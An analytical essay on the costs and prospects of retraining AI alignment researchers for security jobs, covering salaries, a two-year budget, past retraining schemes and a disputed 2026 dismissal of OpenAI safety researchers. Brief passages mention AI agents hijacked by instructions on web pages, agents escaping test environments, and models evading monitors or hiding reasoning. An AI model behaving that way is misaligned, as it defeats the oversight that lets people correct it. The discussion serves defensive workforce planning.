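A nonprofit might hope to hire alignment researchers into security roles for less than it would pay security researchers. Many alignment researchers have already accepted less pay for work they believe in, and some would presumably do so again. At Apollo, the midpoint of the London salary range is £150,000 for the monitoring researcher and £166,500 for the security researcher, so paying someone who switched the monitoring salary would save about 10%.

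But the two jobs require different amounts of experience. Apollo wants at least two years of research on language models for the first and at least five years of hands-on security work for the second. Some of the 10% saving comes from hiring a more junior person, and a researcher who is senior in alignment may not accept a junior's salary while retraining.

Competition from frontier companies also limits the saving. A copy of Anthropic's alignment advert from March 2025 gave a minimum salary of $280,000. The minimum was $315,000 in January 2026 and $350,000 by March, a rise of 25% in a year. The maximum fell from $625,000 to $340,000 and then rose to $500,000, possibly because the adverts covered different levels of seniority. The rising minimum still matters to a nonprofit, because it is the least a researcher who gets one of these jobs can expect.

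Security engineers are becoming more expensive as well. Lea Kissner, LinkedIn's chief information security officer, told The Indian Express that midlevel engineers were asking for higher pay and more interesting work. If security pay rises faster than alignment pay, alignment researchers could become relatively cheaper to hire even as their salaries rise. A nonprofit that offers unusually interesting problems might also hire a security engineer for less than a frontier company would have to pay.

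For its AI security researcher role, Apollo Research wants security people who can learn about AI safety, "not AI safety researchers who need to learn security". This preference deserves some weight because Apollo employs many safety researchers and could have tried to retrain one. But it is one employer's view of one job, and Apollo encourages people who don't meet every requirement to apply.

### A two-year budget for a nonprofit

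Suppose a London nonprofit needs one person for conventional security work and pays what Apollo pays. It can hire an experienced security engineer at £166,500, or use an alignment researcher who is paid £150,000 and needs a year of training.

This comparison assumes payroll tax, pension and benefits add 20% to each salary. The nonprofit pays a recruiter 20% of the engineer's first-year salary to find them, and the engineer spends a month learning how the organisation uses AI. The nonprofit already knows the researcher, so it pays no recruitment fee. During the training year, the researcher does no useful security work and takes up a fifth of the time of another security engineer, who is also paid £166,500.

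| Over two years | Experienced security engineer | Alignment researcher with a year of training |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £333,000 | £300,000 |
| Payroll tax, pension and benefits | £66,600 | £60,000 |
| Recruiter's fee | £33,300 | – |
| Courses and practice systems | – | £10,000 |
| Supervisor's time | – | £40,000 |
| **Total** | **£432,900** | **£410,000** |
| Months of useful security work | 23 | 12 |
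| Cost per useful month | £18,800 | £34,200 |

The researcher saves the nonprofit about £23,000 but does 11 fewer months of security work. Each useful month costs about 80% more.

That result doesn't depend much on the salaries. If the researcher accepted £100,000, the bottom of Apollo's range, and the engineer were paid £189,000, the researcher would still cost about £24,200 per useful month, compared with £21,400 for the engineer. Even if the researcher did half a normal job while training in the first year, each of their useful months would cost about a fifth more than the engineer's.

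A slow search for the engineer changes little. If the post stayed empty for six months, as many senior posts did in the SANS Institute's survey, the nonprofit would pay no salary in that time. Over the two years it would spend £333,000 and get 17 months of work, which is still less money and more work than with the researcher. The delay could be a serious problem if the organisation had no other protection, but a researcher in the first half of a training year would do little to help.

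The length of training makes a much bigger difference. At these salaries, the researcher is better value if training takes less than about four months. A researcher who already designs monitors for AI agents could quite plausibly be trained that quickly, but one learning network security from scratch is unlikely to be. A nonprofit with work in agent containment should therefore budget for that job separately from conventional security.

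Most of the small saving may disappear in the second year, because the researcher, once trained, can reasonably expect to earn what other security engineers do. Raising the salary to £166,500 would cost another £19,800, including payroll tax and benefits, and leave the nonprofit only about £3,000 better off. If it refused the raise and the researcher left at the end of the first year, it would have spent £230,000 on someone who had done no useful security work for it. An experienced engineer may leave too, but will probably have fixed some security problems first.

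Some nonprofits may underestimate these costs because they already employ the researcher. They would pay the salary regardless, so their accounts would show only about £50,000 of new spending, for courses and a supervisor's time. But that salary used to fund alignment research, and if the research was worth paying for, losing it is part of the cost of the move.

A supervisor may also be hard to find. Apollo Research's infrastructure and security team had three people when it advertised for a security researcher, so supervision that took a fifth of one person's time would have used about 7% of the team's capacity. A nonprofit with no security staff would have nobody to train the researcher, so its first security hire must already know the work. It can consider retraining a colleague after that.

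## Why people take security or alignment work, and what makes them leave

Even a nonprofit that can afford an experienced security engineer may not find one who wants the job. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, began looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018 and still had nobody more than a year later. Two of its staff, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, reported this in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019). They suggested that people already worried about global catastrophic risks (GCRs), such as engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control, should consider learning security. The safety community has discussed the idea ever since.

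### Open Philanthropy's failed search

Open Philanthropy wanted to hire someone to work out which security measures were feasible for the organisations it funded, help put them in place, and build a field of security experts concerned with catastrophic risk. Senior professionals told Zabel and Muehlhauser that the job market favoured candidates. A talented candidate could manage a large team on an interesting project elsewhere, for six or seven figures a year. The job at Open Philanthropy carried less prestige in the field and didn't match any standard title, which could put off candidates thinking about their next job.

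Open Philanthropy also found it hard to attract and judge candidates because its staff knew little about the security field. They were wary of showing a newcomer sensitive information and the weak points in their systems. They also worried that organisations dependent on Open Philanthropy's money would feel obliged to work with its expert despite having doubts about that person.

One reader commented that he had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no harder than other hiring. He guessed that $200 an hour or more would buy competent help with cloud servers. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants but needed a person who could think through unfamiliar threats, including attacks by states, and design partly custom defences. The failed search is therefore better evidence about unusual jobs than about the security market as a whole.

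Zabel and Muehlhauser thought that people already worried about catastrophic risk would be more willing to take a security job, because they would care about the work and mind its drawbacks less. They also expected these recruits to choose different priorities. In AI, they might focus on state attackers and on problems specific to very advanced systems. In biosecurity, they might spend more time with academics and think tanks, whose research on preventing an attack could help someone plan one.

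People who trained in security and found no directly relevant job would still have a well-paid profession, but Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended the switch only to those who could accept not finding such a job within a couple of years.

### The forecast seven years later

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for roughly 3 to 15 security experts in jobs focused on catastrophic risk. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years. They called demand for more than 75 "plausible" if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

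Demand has very probably passed 25 already, three years earlier than forecast. Whether it has passed 75 depends on whether one counts full-time equivalents, which Chaver estimates at 40 to 60, or contributors, which she estimates at 120. Her figures include some researchers who are not security experts, which makes them too high for this comparison, but they leave out unfilled jobs, which the forecast of demand includes.

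Ma reports Anthropic hiring 33 counter-intelligence staff in 2026, who would exceed the lower threshold on their own if they all counted. Most of them probably shouldn't count, because a company has good commercial reasons to stop spies even if it isn't concerned about catastrophe. Commercial hiring has also weakened the case of people who advised against security careers early on because they doubted there would be enough high-impact jobs. Someone who learns security now has a better chance of finding a job at a frontier company, but also faces more competition for it.

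### What security professionals want from work

In ISC2's 2025 survey, 80% of security professionals said they were passionate about their work and 68% were satisfied with their current job. Yet 48% felt exhausted from trying to keep up with new threats and technologies, and 47% felt overwhelmed by their workload. At least 28% must have been both passionate and exhausted, so caring about the work evidently doesn't prevent burnout.

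Three-quarters expected to stay with their employer for the next year, and 66% for the next two years. A nonprofit budgeting for an experienced engineer over two years should allow for a real chance that they will leave early.

In the same survey, 31% of respondents said opportunities for advancement kept them engaged at work, and 23% said the same of unexpected rewards, such as a bonus or an extra day off. A safety organisation with a three-person security team can offer few promotions, though it can easily give people a day off.

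These answers come from people who were still in the profession, and an intention to stay only roughly predicts whether someone will. ISACA, another professional body, asked in its *State of Cybersecurity 2023* why security staff leave. The most common answers were recruitment by other companies and poor pay, with stress further down the list. But recruitment describes how people left more than why. They may have responded to a recruiter because they were exhausted.

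The evidence that interesting problems attract people is weaker. The LinkedIn security chief's remark that midlevel engineers want them is one executive's impression. Public service is even harder to assess as a motive. People who spend decades at the FBI or NSA accept less than companies would pay them, which suggests that duty matters to some of them, but they may also stay for the government pension or for access to secrets they could see nowhere else.

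### What alignment researchers want

Alignment researchers who explain their motives in public often cite the danger of AI. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he did not want to join a race to build self-improving AI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Jasmine Wang signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development while she still worked at OpenAI.

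Such statements are weak evidence about the several hundred people in the field. Someone who stays because the problems are interesting or the pay is good has little reason to announce it. Choice of employer is slightly better evidence, since some researchers work at nonprofits when a frontier company might pay them far more. But a few of them may value their independence more than the mission, and others may not have had an offer.

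If the public cases are at all typical, security engineers and alignment researchers leave for different reasons. A security engineer may leave for a better offer or after a gruelling year. An alignment researcher may turn down better offers and stay through a gruelling year, but resign over a change in the company's plans. An employer who recruits alignment researchers into security should expect some of them to remain willing to resign over such a change, and working in security may also make them more likely to leave for the reasons security engineers do.

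### Secrecy, divided loyalty and night calls

Alignment researchers are used to publishing papers, which earn them credit, let outsiders find their mistakes and help them get their next job. A security engineer who discovers a way to steal a model's weights reports it to a handful of colleagues. Zabel and Muehlhauser listed discretion and comfort with long periods of confidential work among the qualities that someone switching into security should have. When asked why they expected the training to be so challenging, they mainly cited its technical difficulty but agreed that secrecy was part of the reason.

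How much freedom to publish a switcher gives up depends on the job. Anthropic prefers candidates for its offensive hardware security post to have given several conference talks, so people who attack systems can evidently publish some of what they learn. An insider-risk investigator can publish almost nothing about a case, because it concerns a named colleague who may be innocent.

Outside assessors can publish more, though they also face limits. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which is sending six people to work inside the company for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, according to the terms quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees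 tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Security staff at a frontier company help it keep its secrets and therefore its lead, which is a problem for those who think the company is building AI recklessly. Zabel and Muehlhauser gave reasons to do the job anyway. A thief might deploy a stolen system less carefully than its developer would, and a company that doesn't fear theft may be willing to spend longer on safety checks. A researcher who accepts these reasons can campaign for slower development and still want the weights protected.

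The argument justifies guarding weights much better than it justifies secrecy in general. Part of a security department's job is to stop employees from telling outsiders what the company wants to keep private. If the secret is a failed safety test or a design that makes models harder to supervise, an alignment researcher who has switched to security may think outsiders ought to know.

In late 2026, employees of frontier companies had several reasons to disagree with their employers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general accused the company of putting growth and rapid development before safety. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would make it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run. A researcher who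 switches into security can't know in advance which company will do something they find intolerable.

The third difficulty is having less control over the working day. Researchers normally decide which experiment to run next, and a bad result can wait until Monday, but a defender on call has to deal with an alarm when it comes, even if it is the fourth false one that night. If six people take turns being on call for a week, each is on call for almost nine weeks a year. The only security engineer at a small nonprofit may never be entirely off duty.

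Switchers can avoid some of this by choosing jobs in standards, hardware testing or the design of monitoring for AI agents. But somebody still has to answer the alarms, and a designer who has spent a few weeks doing so will probably build a system that raises fewer false ones. Employers might ask switchers to take a few shifts before either side commits to the move, so that those who hate the work find out early.

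### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on alignment. OpenAI said the three employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

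The dispute was about how much of a model's reasoning people can see. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read these steps to catch misbehaviour. Balesni had been campaigning inside OpenAI for companies to agree not to adopt designs that would hide them. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the article "confused", and the company began looking for the source of a leak.

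Investigators suspected three OpenAI researchers of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face breach. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

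The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the company's reply, and Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers' posts. The two sides disagree on most of the important points.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
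|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear rules on sensitive information, and the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. | They received no written explanation. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. |
| Leaks | An internal investigation confirmed that they had mishandled information. The company's statement does not say what it was. | All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. |
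| Use of Signal | The company had not approved it, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. |
| Contact with METR | OpenAI works with outside safety groups and was about to expand that work. | Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although he was its main technical contact for the investigation. |
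| An executive's email | Wang's access was not itself a problem. | Wang says OpenAI told her that it was firing her for repeatedly opening the executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. |

In their letter, they also deny being the source for The Information's article, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026). Greenblatt says he never shares confidential information with reporters.

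The public record doesn't settle who is right, because outsiders can't check the deleted Signal messages and OpenAI has kept the rest of its evidence private. Researchers worried about hackers value self-deleting messages because they leave less to steal, but investigators see them as missing evidence. An alignment researcher moving into security needs to understand both views, and should keep work conversations on channels the employer has approved.

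OpenAI had fired another alignment researcher over an alleged leak in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* identifies him as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Huxiu recounts that after the 2023 break-in at the employee forum, he had written to the board that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign powers from stealing its secrets. Aschenbrenner disputed the leak, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

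None of these people worked in the security department. An alignment researcher who moved there would see more secrets and might have to enforce the rules against former colleagues. In a case like the one in 2026, a researcher now working on insider risk could have to ask a friend to unlock a phone.

### What an employer gains and risks

The recruitment advantage that Zabel and Muehlhauser described still seems real for nonprofits. A nonprofit can't match a frontier company's pay, so it needs people who want something else from the job. A frontier company can pay the market rate and relies less on people volunteering for odd or obscure posts, but it may still struggle to interest good people in threats that no customer has asked it to address.

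Only part of their argument about priorities still holds. In 2019 it was reasonable to suppose that an ordinary security chief would pay too little attention to foreign states. Frontier companies have since filled whole teams with people who used to track foreign spies professionally, and these recruits take China seriously whether or not they worry about human extinction. Someone who worries about catastrophe is now more likely to differ from them by paying attention to dangers from the AI agents themselves.

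Employers may fear what people who take security jobs because they worry about AI will disclose. 80,000 Hours recommends security careers to such people. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (December 2026), Wiblin called for staff at AI companies to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out. He doesn't ask anyone to steal weights, but a hiring manager who read both pieces of advice could still wonder whose side an applicant would take in a dispute.

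Wiblin also thinks companies behave better because they fear losing staff who come to see them as the villains. If so, employees' willingness to leave benefits people outside the company. It is less useful in a security department, where a sudden resignation may leave nobody who understands a system.

A few disputed dismissals at one company are too little evidence to tell whether mission-driven employees disclose secrets more often than others. The engineer accused of hiding a recording device at OpenAI has no reported connection with the safety community. A company that screened out people with strong views on AI risk would lose good candidates and might not be any harder to infiltrate.

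Clear rules would probably help more. Anthropic is giving METR's staff "employee-like access" and has told its employees to share information with them, except in categories it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. Hindustan Times reports that Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for dealing with auditors. Before taking the job, a switcher could ask for written rules on whom they may talk to, on which channels and about what, and whom to tell if they think the company is hiding a danger. They could then consider the employer's answer, or lack of one, when deciding whether to accept.

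The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut out independent assessors. OpenAI has since signed the agreements with Apollo and the others, so it has not shut assessors out entirely, but Zvi argues that the access still falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for doing so, but fear among employees could still make the company less secure, because a good security team depends on people reporting their own mistakes.

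### Whether security professionals can acquire the same concern

A reader of the 2019 post suggested that it might make sense to do the reverse and persuade experienced security professionals to care about catastrophic risk. The reader, who had known many security people at university and had once tried to hire a security officer, suspected that becoming good at security was harder than becoming good at machine learning.

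The same reader saw it as an obstacle that many of the security people in question thought the safety community's worries were mistaken. But plenty of them feared that surveillance could help a totalitarian government entrench itself permanently, which is already a worry about a lasting global disaster. Someone with that fear may only need to hear how a stolen or disloyal AI system could bring the disaster about, and that takes less explaining than starting with human extinction.

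Zabel and Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy explained in the comments on their post that they had struggled to find experienced experts who readily adapted their thinking to unusual threats. But in 2019 they had to ask candidates to imagine an AI system breaking out of its test environment. Since July 2026, recruiters have been able to show candidates the incident reports from Hugging Face, and incident responders who have spent a week cleaning up after AI agents are unlikely to need a philosophical argument that agents can be dangerous.

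At least one security specialist values a safeguard that alignment researchers have campaigned for. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead technical work on AI security at Meta, told the Wall Street Journal that the way models write out their reasoning was a "happy coincidence that we want to hang onto". Saxe is one person with unusual experience of AI, so his view doesn't show how many other security specialists would agree.

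For many jobs, it may not matter much whether someone worries about extinction from AI. An engineer who privately thinks such talk is silly can still do very good work restricting what an AI agent can access, because their manager has already decided that the work is worth doing. Personal concern matters more when nobody else sets the priorities, as when someone founds an organisation, chooses a research programme or is a nonprofit's only security officer. Employers filling those posts can ask candidates which weaknesses they would fix first, and check whether they include the unlikely but disastrous ones.

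## How long retraining takes and how often it works

Security professionals can learn enough about AI much faster than AI specialists can learn enough about security, according to 80,000 Hours. If that is right, an organisation that needs staff quickly should hire security engineers and have them study AI. Nobody seems to have trained both groups for the same job and compared them, so the best available evidence is what employers ask for and how other people who retrained in security fared.

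### Why security people may have less to learn

80,000 Hours thinks most of these jobs require only conceptual knowledge of AI, which people can teach themselves or pick up at work. An engineer who limits an AI agent's access has to know that the agent can write and run its own code and that a web page can contain instructions that hijack it, but doesn't have to know how to train an agent. Security takes longer to learn because it involves more technical material and people need time to get used to thinking like an attacker.

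The guide also describes a field with far more junior people than senior ones. A retrained researcher would start as another junior, while someone who has managed a security team can direct the juniors straight away.

Part of the difference comes from holding the engineer and the researcher to different standards. The engineer has to learn enough about AI to apply an existing skill, but the researcher has to learn enough security for a company to trust them with a live system. If the job were to design an experiment on whether a model deliberately evades its monitor, the engineer would be the beginner. 80,000 Hours itself thinks research is most valuable when it combines hands-on security experience with an understanding of machine-learning systems. Its claim is most convincing for infrastructure, hardware and verification, where it thinks demand is most acute, and least convincing for agent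 containment.

Course lengths give a rough idea of how long retraining takes. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches newcomers about AI risk, runs a 25-to-30-hour introductory course that 80,000 Hours recommends to security people who want background. The security courses described below take eight to 19 weeks and prepare people for entry-level jobs. But an introduction to AI risk doesn't teach anyone to spot a poisoned data set, and only 38% of organisations in the SANS Institute survey gave their staff comprehensive training in AI security. Many engineers would have to teach themselves those skills, as Brian Gaudenti did when he built apps with AI tools between jobs.

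80,000 Hours is trying to recruit security professionals, so it has a reason to tell them they have already done the hard part. But employers seem to agree, since Apollo and the frontier companies mostly ask for security experience first and treat AI knowledge as a bonus.

### Routes into security work

Most of the programmes 80,000 Hours lists for experienced people are designed for security professionals moving towards AI. An alignment researcher who joined one might do useful security research and meet future colleagues, but would not learn to run a company's defences.

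- **A rotation or junior post in a large company's security team.** A rotation of six to 12 months is long enough to learn on live systems, and the researcher keeps a salary. It helps to work at the company already, because the security team can then ask colleagues whether the person is careful. The main obstacle is the manager who has to lend a researcher. The US government has a scheme in which cyber staff can spend six to 12 months at another agency, as GAO describes, but it failed to gain broad adoption, according to HSToday, a news site on homeland security. For people applying from outside, the problem is finding someone with time to teach them. In the SANS Institute survey, 60% of organisations named workload as the biggest barrier to training.

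- **Anthropic Fellows.** Fellows do four months of full-time research with a mentor at Anthropic, and some of the projects are in security. For its 2026 groups the company asked for strong Python and the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and paid $3,850 a week. Anthropic has said that more than 40% of its first fellows joined the company full-time, but that group worked on alignment, so the figure doesn't show how many people the programme can move into security.

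- **Heron's Research Fellowship.** 80,000 Hours recommends this one to experienced professionals, and Heron also advises people on careers in AI security. It suits a security engineer who wants to try AI research better than a researcher who wants to become a security engineer.

- **MATS and ERA.** MATS lasts 12 weeks and ERA, in Cambridge, ten. Both are full-time, give participants a mentor and pay them. 80,000 Hours suggests MATS for people early in their careers, and ERA for professionals who want to study one security issue in depth. Most MATS alumni go on to work in AI safety, so the programme's good record with jobs is mainly a record of training alignment researchers. Someone who already is one would gain little unless the mentor worked in security.

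- **Short bootcamps.** A week-long AI security bootcamp is a cheap way for a researcher to find out whether they enjoy the work. It can't make them employable.

- **Funded career transitions.** Coefficient Giving makes grants to people changing careers. A grant can pay for months of study, but doesn't come with a supervisor, a live system or a job. Course fees can also be high. SANS Institute (2019) put the value of its scholarships at about $6 million for more than 450 students, or roughly $13,000 each, presumably at its own prices.

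Of these, the internal rotation looks best for an alignment researcher who wants conventional security work, because it is the only route that combines practice, supervision and an employer who can offer a job at the end. Dorothy Aronson, who helped lead the US government's retraining effort, told Federal Times (*Workforce leaders hope to solve cyber reskilling challenges*, 2019) that she wanted to hire people who were productive 80% of the time and learning for the other 20%. A researcher who builds monitors for AI agents could do that from the first week, because they would spend the productive time on work they already do.

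### What happened to people who retrained

Governments have paid for several schemes that trained beginners for security work in a few months. Most students passed their exams, but fewer got security jobs.

| Scheme | Intake | Training completed | Security jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Retraining Academy, 2017 | 55 | Many scored 90% or more in their exams | Two at graduation, with others interviewing |
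| Northern Ireland's academy, from 2017 | – | 24 finished | 13 offers |
| US Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy, first class, 2019 | 30, from more than 1,500 applicants | Most earned two certificates | No transfers by January 2020 |
| US Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy, second class, 2019 | 20, from 600 applicants | 19 finished | About four selected, by the contractor's account |
| Upskill in Cyber, UK, 2022 | 217, from 1,876 applicants | 149 had passed both exams by mid-November | 39 by mid-November |

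The US academy is the most instructive failure. It trained federal employees from outside IT as cyber defence analysts, who watch networks for intruders. The first class lasted 13 weeks, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Reskilling Grads Gained Valuable Skills But Not New Jobs Yet* (2019). Federal News Network reported that the pass rate was among the highest that SANS, which taught the course, had ever seen.

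Mary Gabriel, who bought equipment for the Coast Guard, was one of the graduates. She had learned enough about attacks to better weigh the cost of securing a ship's systems against the risk. But she was too senior for the jobs the course had prepared her for, and she told reporters that if there was a path, she hadn't found it.

Her classmates also held mid-career grades, while the analyst jobs were at lower ones. FCW's *Lessons of the Cyber Reskilling Academy* (2021) explains that they generally needed a year's experience in the field to enter at their own grade. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects the fairness of federal employment, pointed out in *Issues of Merit* (2020) that federal pay depends on the job rather than the person. A volunteer who moved into a beginner's job therefore had no protection against a large pay cut. Government Executive's *Merit Board Offers Advice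 to Fix Reskilling Program* (2020) reported that no worker had transferred to a new job.

The contractor that taught the second class was more positive, saying that 20% of the graduates had been "selected for cyber positions", according to FedScoop's *As the Cyber Reskilling Academy's second cohort moves on, trainers reflect*. That would be about four people. Both reports could be true if agencies had selected people who had not yet started. In October 2019, Federal Times reported that two employees were going through background checks for related jobs and a third was on a temporary assignment. *Agencies Post Opportunities for Reskilling Academy Grads* describes nine such assignments that officials later advertised to give graduates some experience.

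The second class may also have started with an advantage. Federal News Network said it consisted only of IT professionals, while FedScoop reported that applicants did not need an IT background.

Britain's Cyber Retraining Academy was free and lasted ten weeks, according to WeAreTheCity's *Apply for a place at Cyber Retraining Academy*. Two graduates, a former bartender and a man with a degree in Spanish, had job offers before the course ended, according to Information Age's *Graduates from Cyber Retraining Academy snapped up by industry*. Computing's *Government Cyber Retraining Academy sees its first graduates get IT jobs* also reported two in jobs, with others interviewing at companies such as Amazon and JP Morgan. Those reports appeared as the course finished, so they cover only the quickest successes and don't show what happened to the rest of the 55.

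The best evidence comes from *Upskill in Cyber Pilot Evaluation* (2023), which the British government commissioned from Ecorys UK and Perspective Economics. The course it evaluated ran online for ten weeks from July 2022 and used some of the same SANS material as the US academy. By 14 November, 39 of the 217 students had security jobs, which is 18% of those who started and 26% of those who had passed both exams. Another 58 had got interviews, and 40 had one exam left to take, so the final figure was probably higher. None of the five employers that the evaluators interviewed had yet hired a student.

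The UK government's *Initial National Cyber Security Skills Strategy* reports that 13 of the 24 people who finished a 19-week academy in Northern Ireland received job offers, a much better rate. Belfast Metropolitan College ran the course for PwC and Black Duck Software, which wanted staff and made the offers. The numbers are tiny, and the British evaluation may have stopped counting earlier. Still, a course seems to work better when an employer has said in advance whom it needs.

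The Government Cyber Security Academy's *Attracting and Upskilling Cyber Security Talent* (2024) describes another British scheme, which hires non-experts and then trains them. The scheme claims to have kept all of them over two years and promoted 20%. These figures come from a publicity leaflet, but hiring people before training them avoids the problem that caused the US academy to fail.

Training companies can claim much higher success rates. The SANS Institute said in 2019 that 90% of its academies' graduates were "employed within six months of graduation". But being employed is easier than getting a new job in security, and many people who enter a retraining scheme already have a job. Two-thirds of applicants to Upskill in Cyber were working when they applied.

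### How alignment researchers would compare

The academies picked their students carefully, so the exam results show what talented beginners can do rather than what an average adult can. Upskill in Cyber accepted about one applicant in nine, mainly on an aptitude test. Some students thought a background in science or computing had helped them on the test. Alignment researchers would probably do well on such a test and in the course, since they already program and are used to learning difficult material quickly. Unlike the former bartender, presumably, many also know somebody at a frontier company.

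They could still get stuck where the US graduates did. An established researcher is about as senior as a mid-career federal employee and may earn more, but would have only enough security experience for an entry-level job. Ecorys UK and Perspective Economics found that some British students with established careers were reluctant to take lower-paid entry-level posts and planned to take more courses to skip them. Another course rarely solves that problem, because employers want people who have already worked in security.

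A doctorate won't help much either. In the SANS Institute survey, only 17% of organisations treated degrees as a hiring priority, compared with 55% for technical capability and 46% for work experience. Certifications were the most common way to check skills, at 64%. SANS sells certifications, so it gains from that finding. Suzette Kent, who founded the US academy and has no such interest, told FCW that she would choose someone with a certificate from the past two years over someone with a ten-year-old degree.

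People who have just retrained may also overestimate how much they have learned. In the British evaluation, 73% of the students surveyed called their security knowledge "advanced" after ten weeks, up from 12% before, though the title of their harder course, Security Essentials, suggests it covered the basics. A researcher who found the material easy may be especially likely to overestimate their knowledge, so an employer should give them a practical task before giving them access to anything important.

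How long a switch takes depends mostly on the job. Nobody seems to have followed a group of alignment researchers through one, so these estimates rest on the courses and job adverts:

- **Agent containment:** three to six months for someone who already designs monitors.
- **Cloud security or detection:** about a year for a good programmer to become useful without constant supervision, and several more years to lead the work.
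- **Conventional offensive testing:** one to two years to do routine tests. Experience against state-level defences takes much longer.
- **Hardware, insider risk and counter-intelligence:** five years or more, which makes this a new career rather than a retraining project.

In its skills strategy, the UK government similarly treats retraining as a quick way to fill many vacancies but warns that some specialist jobs need more time and deeper expertise. Security clearance can add most of a year to any of these estimates.

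### Engineers who improve security without becoming specialists

Companies can also get better security from people who never join the security team. Many break-ins depend on ordinary faults, such as a forgotten server, a password in a shared document or an account with far more access than its owner needs. Good infrastructure engineers remove these faults while building reliable systems. They know which machines the company has, can replace a risky component without stopping everyone's work, and notice when something behaves oddly.

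A security specialist mostly produces a list of problems if nobody is available to make the changes. A small nonprofit may therefore be safer with two good IT people and one specialist than with three specialists. An engineer who already looks after a research group's cloud servers could improve its security more by staying in that job and learning the relevant parts of security than by spending a year becoming a junior analyst.

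Anthropic acted on similar reasoning in August 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is more people than Chaver counted across her shortlist, but keeping a service running is only partly a security job. The engineers had the advantage of already knowing the company's code and having passed its vetting. They would still have needed specialists to tell them which problems mattered to a foreign intelligence service. The company also had to accept slower work on its products.

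Microsoft made a much bigger effort in 2002, after a series of worms had spread through its software. Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features, and the Windows division stopped developing features for about two months. Some 8,500 people took security classes designed for their jobs, then searched their own designs, code and tests for flaws. Michael Howard and Steve Lipner, who worked on the project, described it in *Inside the Windows Security Push* (2003).

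Windows Server 2003 needed less than half as many serious security bulletins in its first year as Windows 2000 had, by Microsoft's own count. Microsoft had also turned off risky features by default and added protections when it compiled the code, so the drop can't all be credited to the training. The search also missed important flaws in Windows Server 2003, including one that the Blaster worm exploited on other versions of Windows in August 2003.

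Microsoft taught 8,500 developers a few things about the security of code they already understood, told them to apply what they had learned, and gave them time to do it. This did not make them security specialists. An AI company could similarly teach its alignment researchers to store experiment data safely, use fewer copies of the weights and give their own agents narrower permissions. The researchers would lose days or weeks of research rather than a year, and the security team would have fewer mistakes to fix.

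This approach suits organisations with many ordinary weaknesses. It is less useful to one that has fixed those and now needs to find a spy or a flaw in a chip.

### Will the skill still be scarce?

Someone who starts retraining now will finish in a different job market. After Mythos proved very good at finding software flaws, Anthropic worked with a few partners to scan critical infrastructure and repair bugs "on a vast scale", according to 80,000 Hours. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI announced GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a model with similar abilities, a week after Mythos.

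AI models are also taking over part of the investigative work. In the SANS Institute survey, 49% of organisations said AI had reduced the time they spent on manual analysis, and 48% reported gains from automating workflows. The US academy trained people for the kind of analyst job that employers have been cutting.

The tasks most exposed to automation have results that somebody can check quickly:

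- searching code for known kinds of flaw and writing a program that demonstrates the flaw;
- sorting alerts, removing duplicates and summarising what happened on a machine;
- drafting detection rules, routine reports and the evidence for an audit;
- comparing thousands of access permissions with a written policy.

A switcher who spends a year learning to do these tasks by hand may find that employers no longer pay for that work. Switchers still have to learn some of it, because checking a model's summary of a break-in requires knowing how to read the logs.

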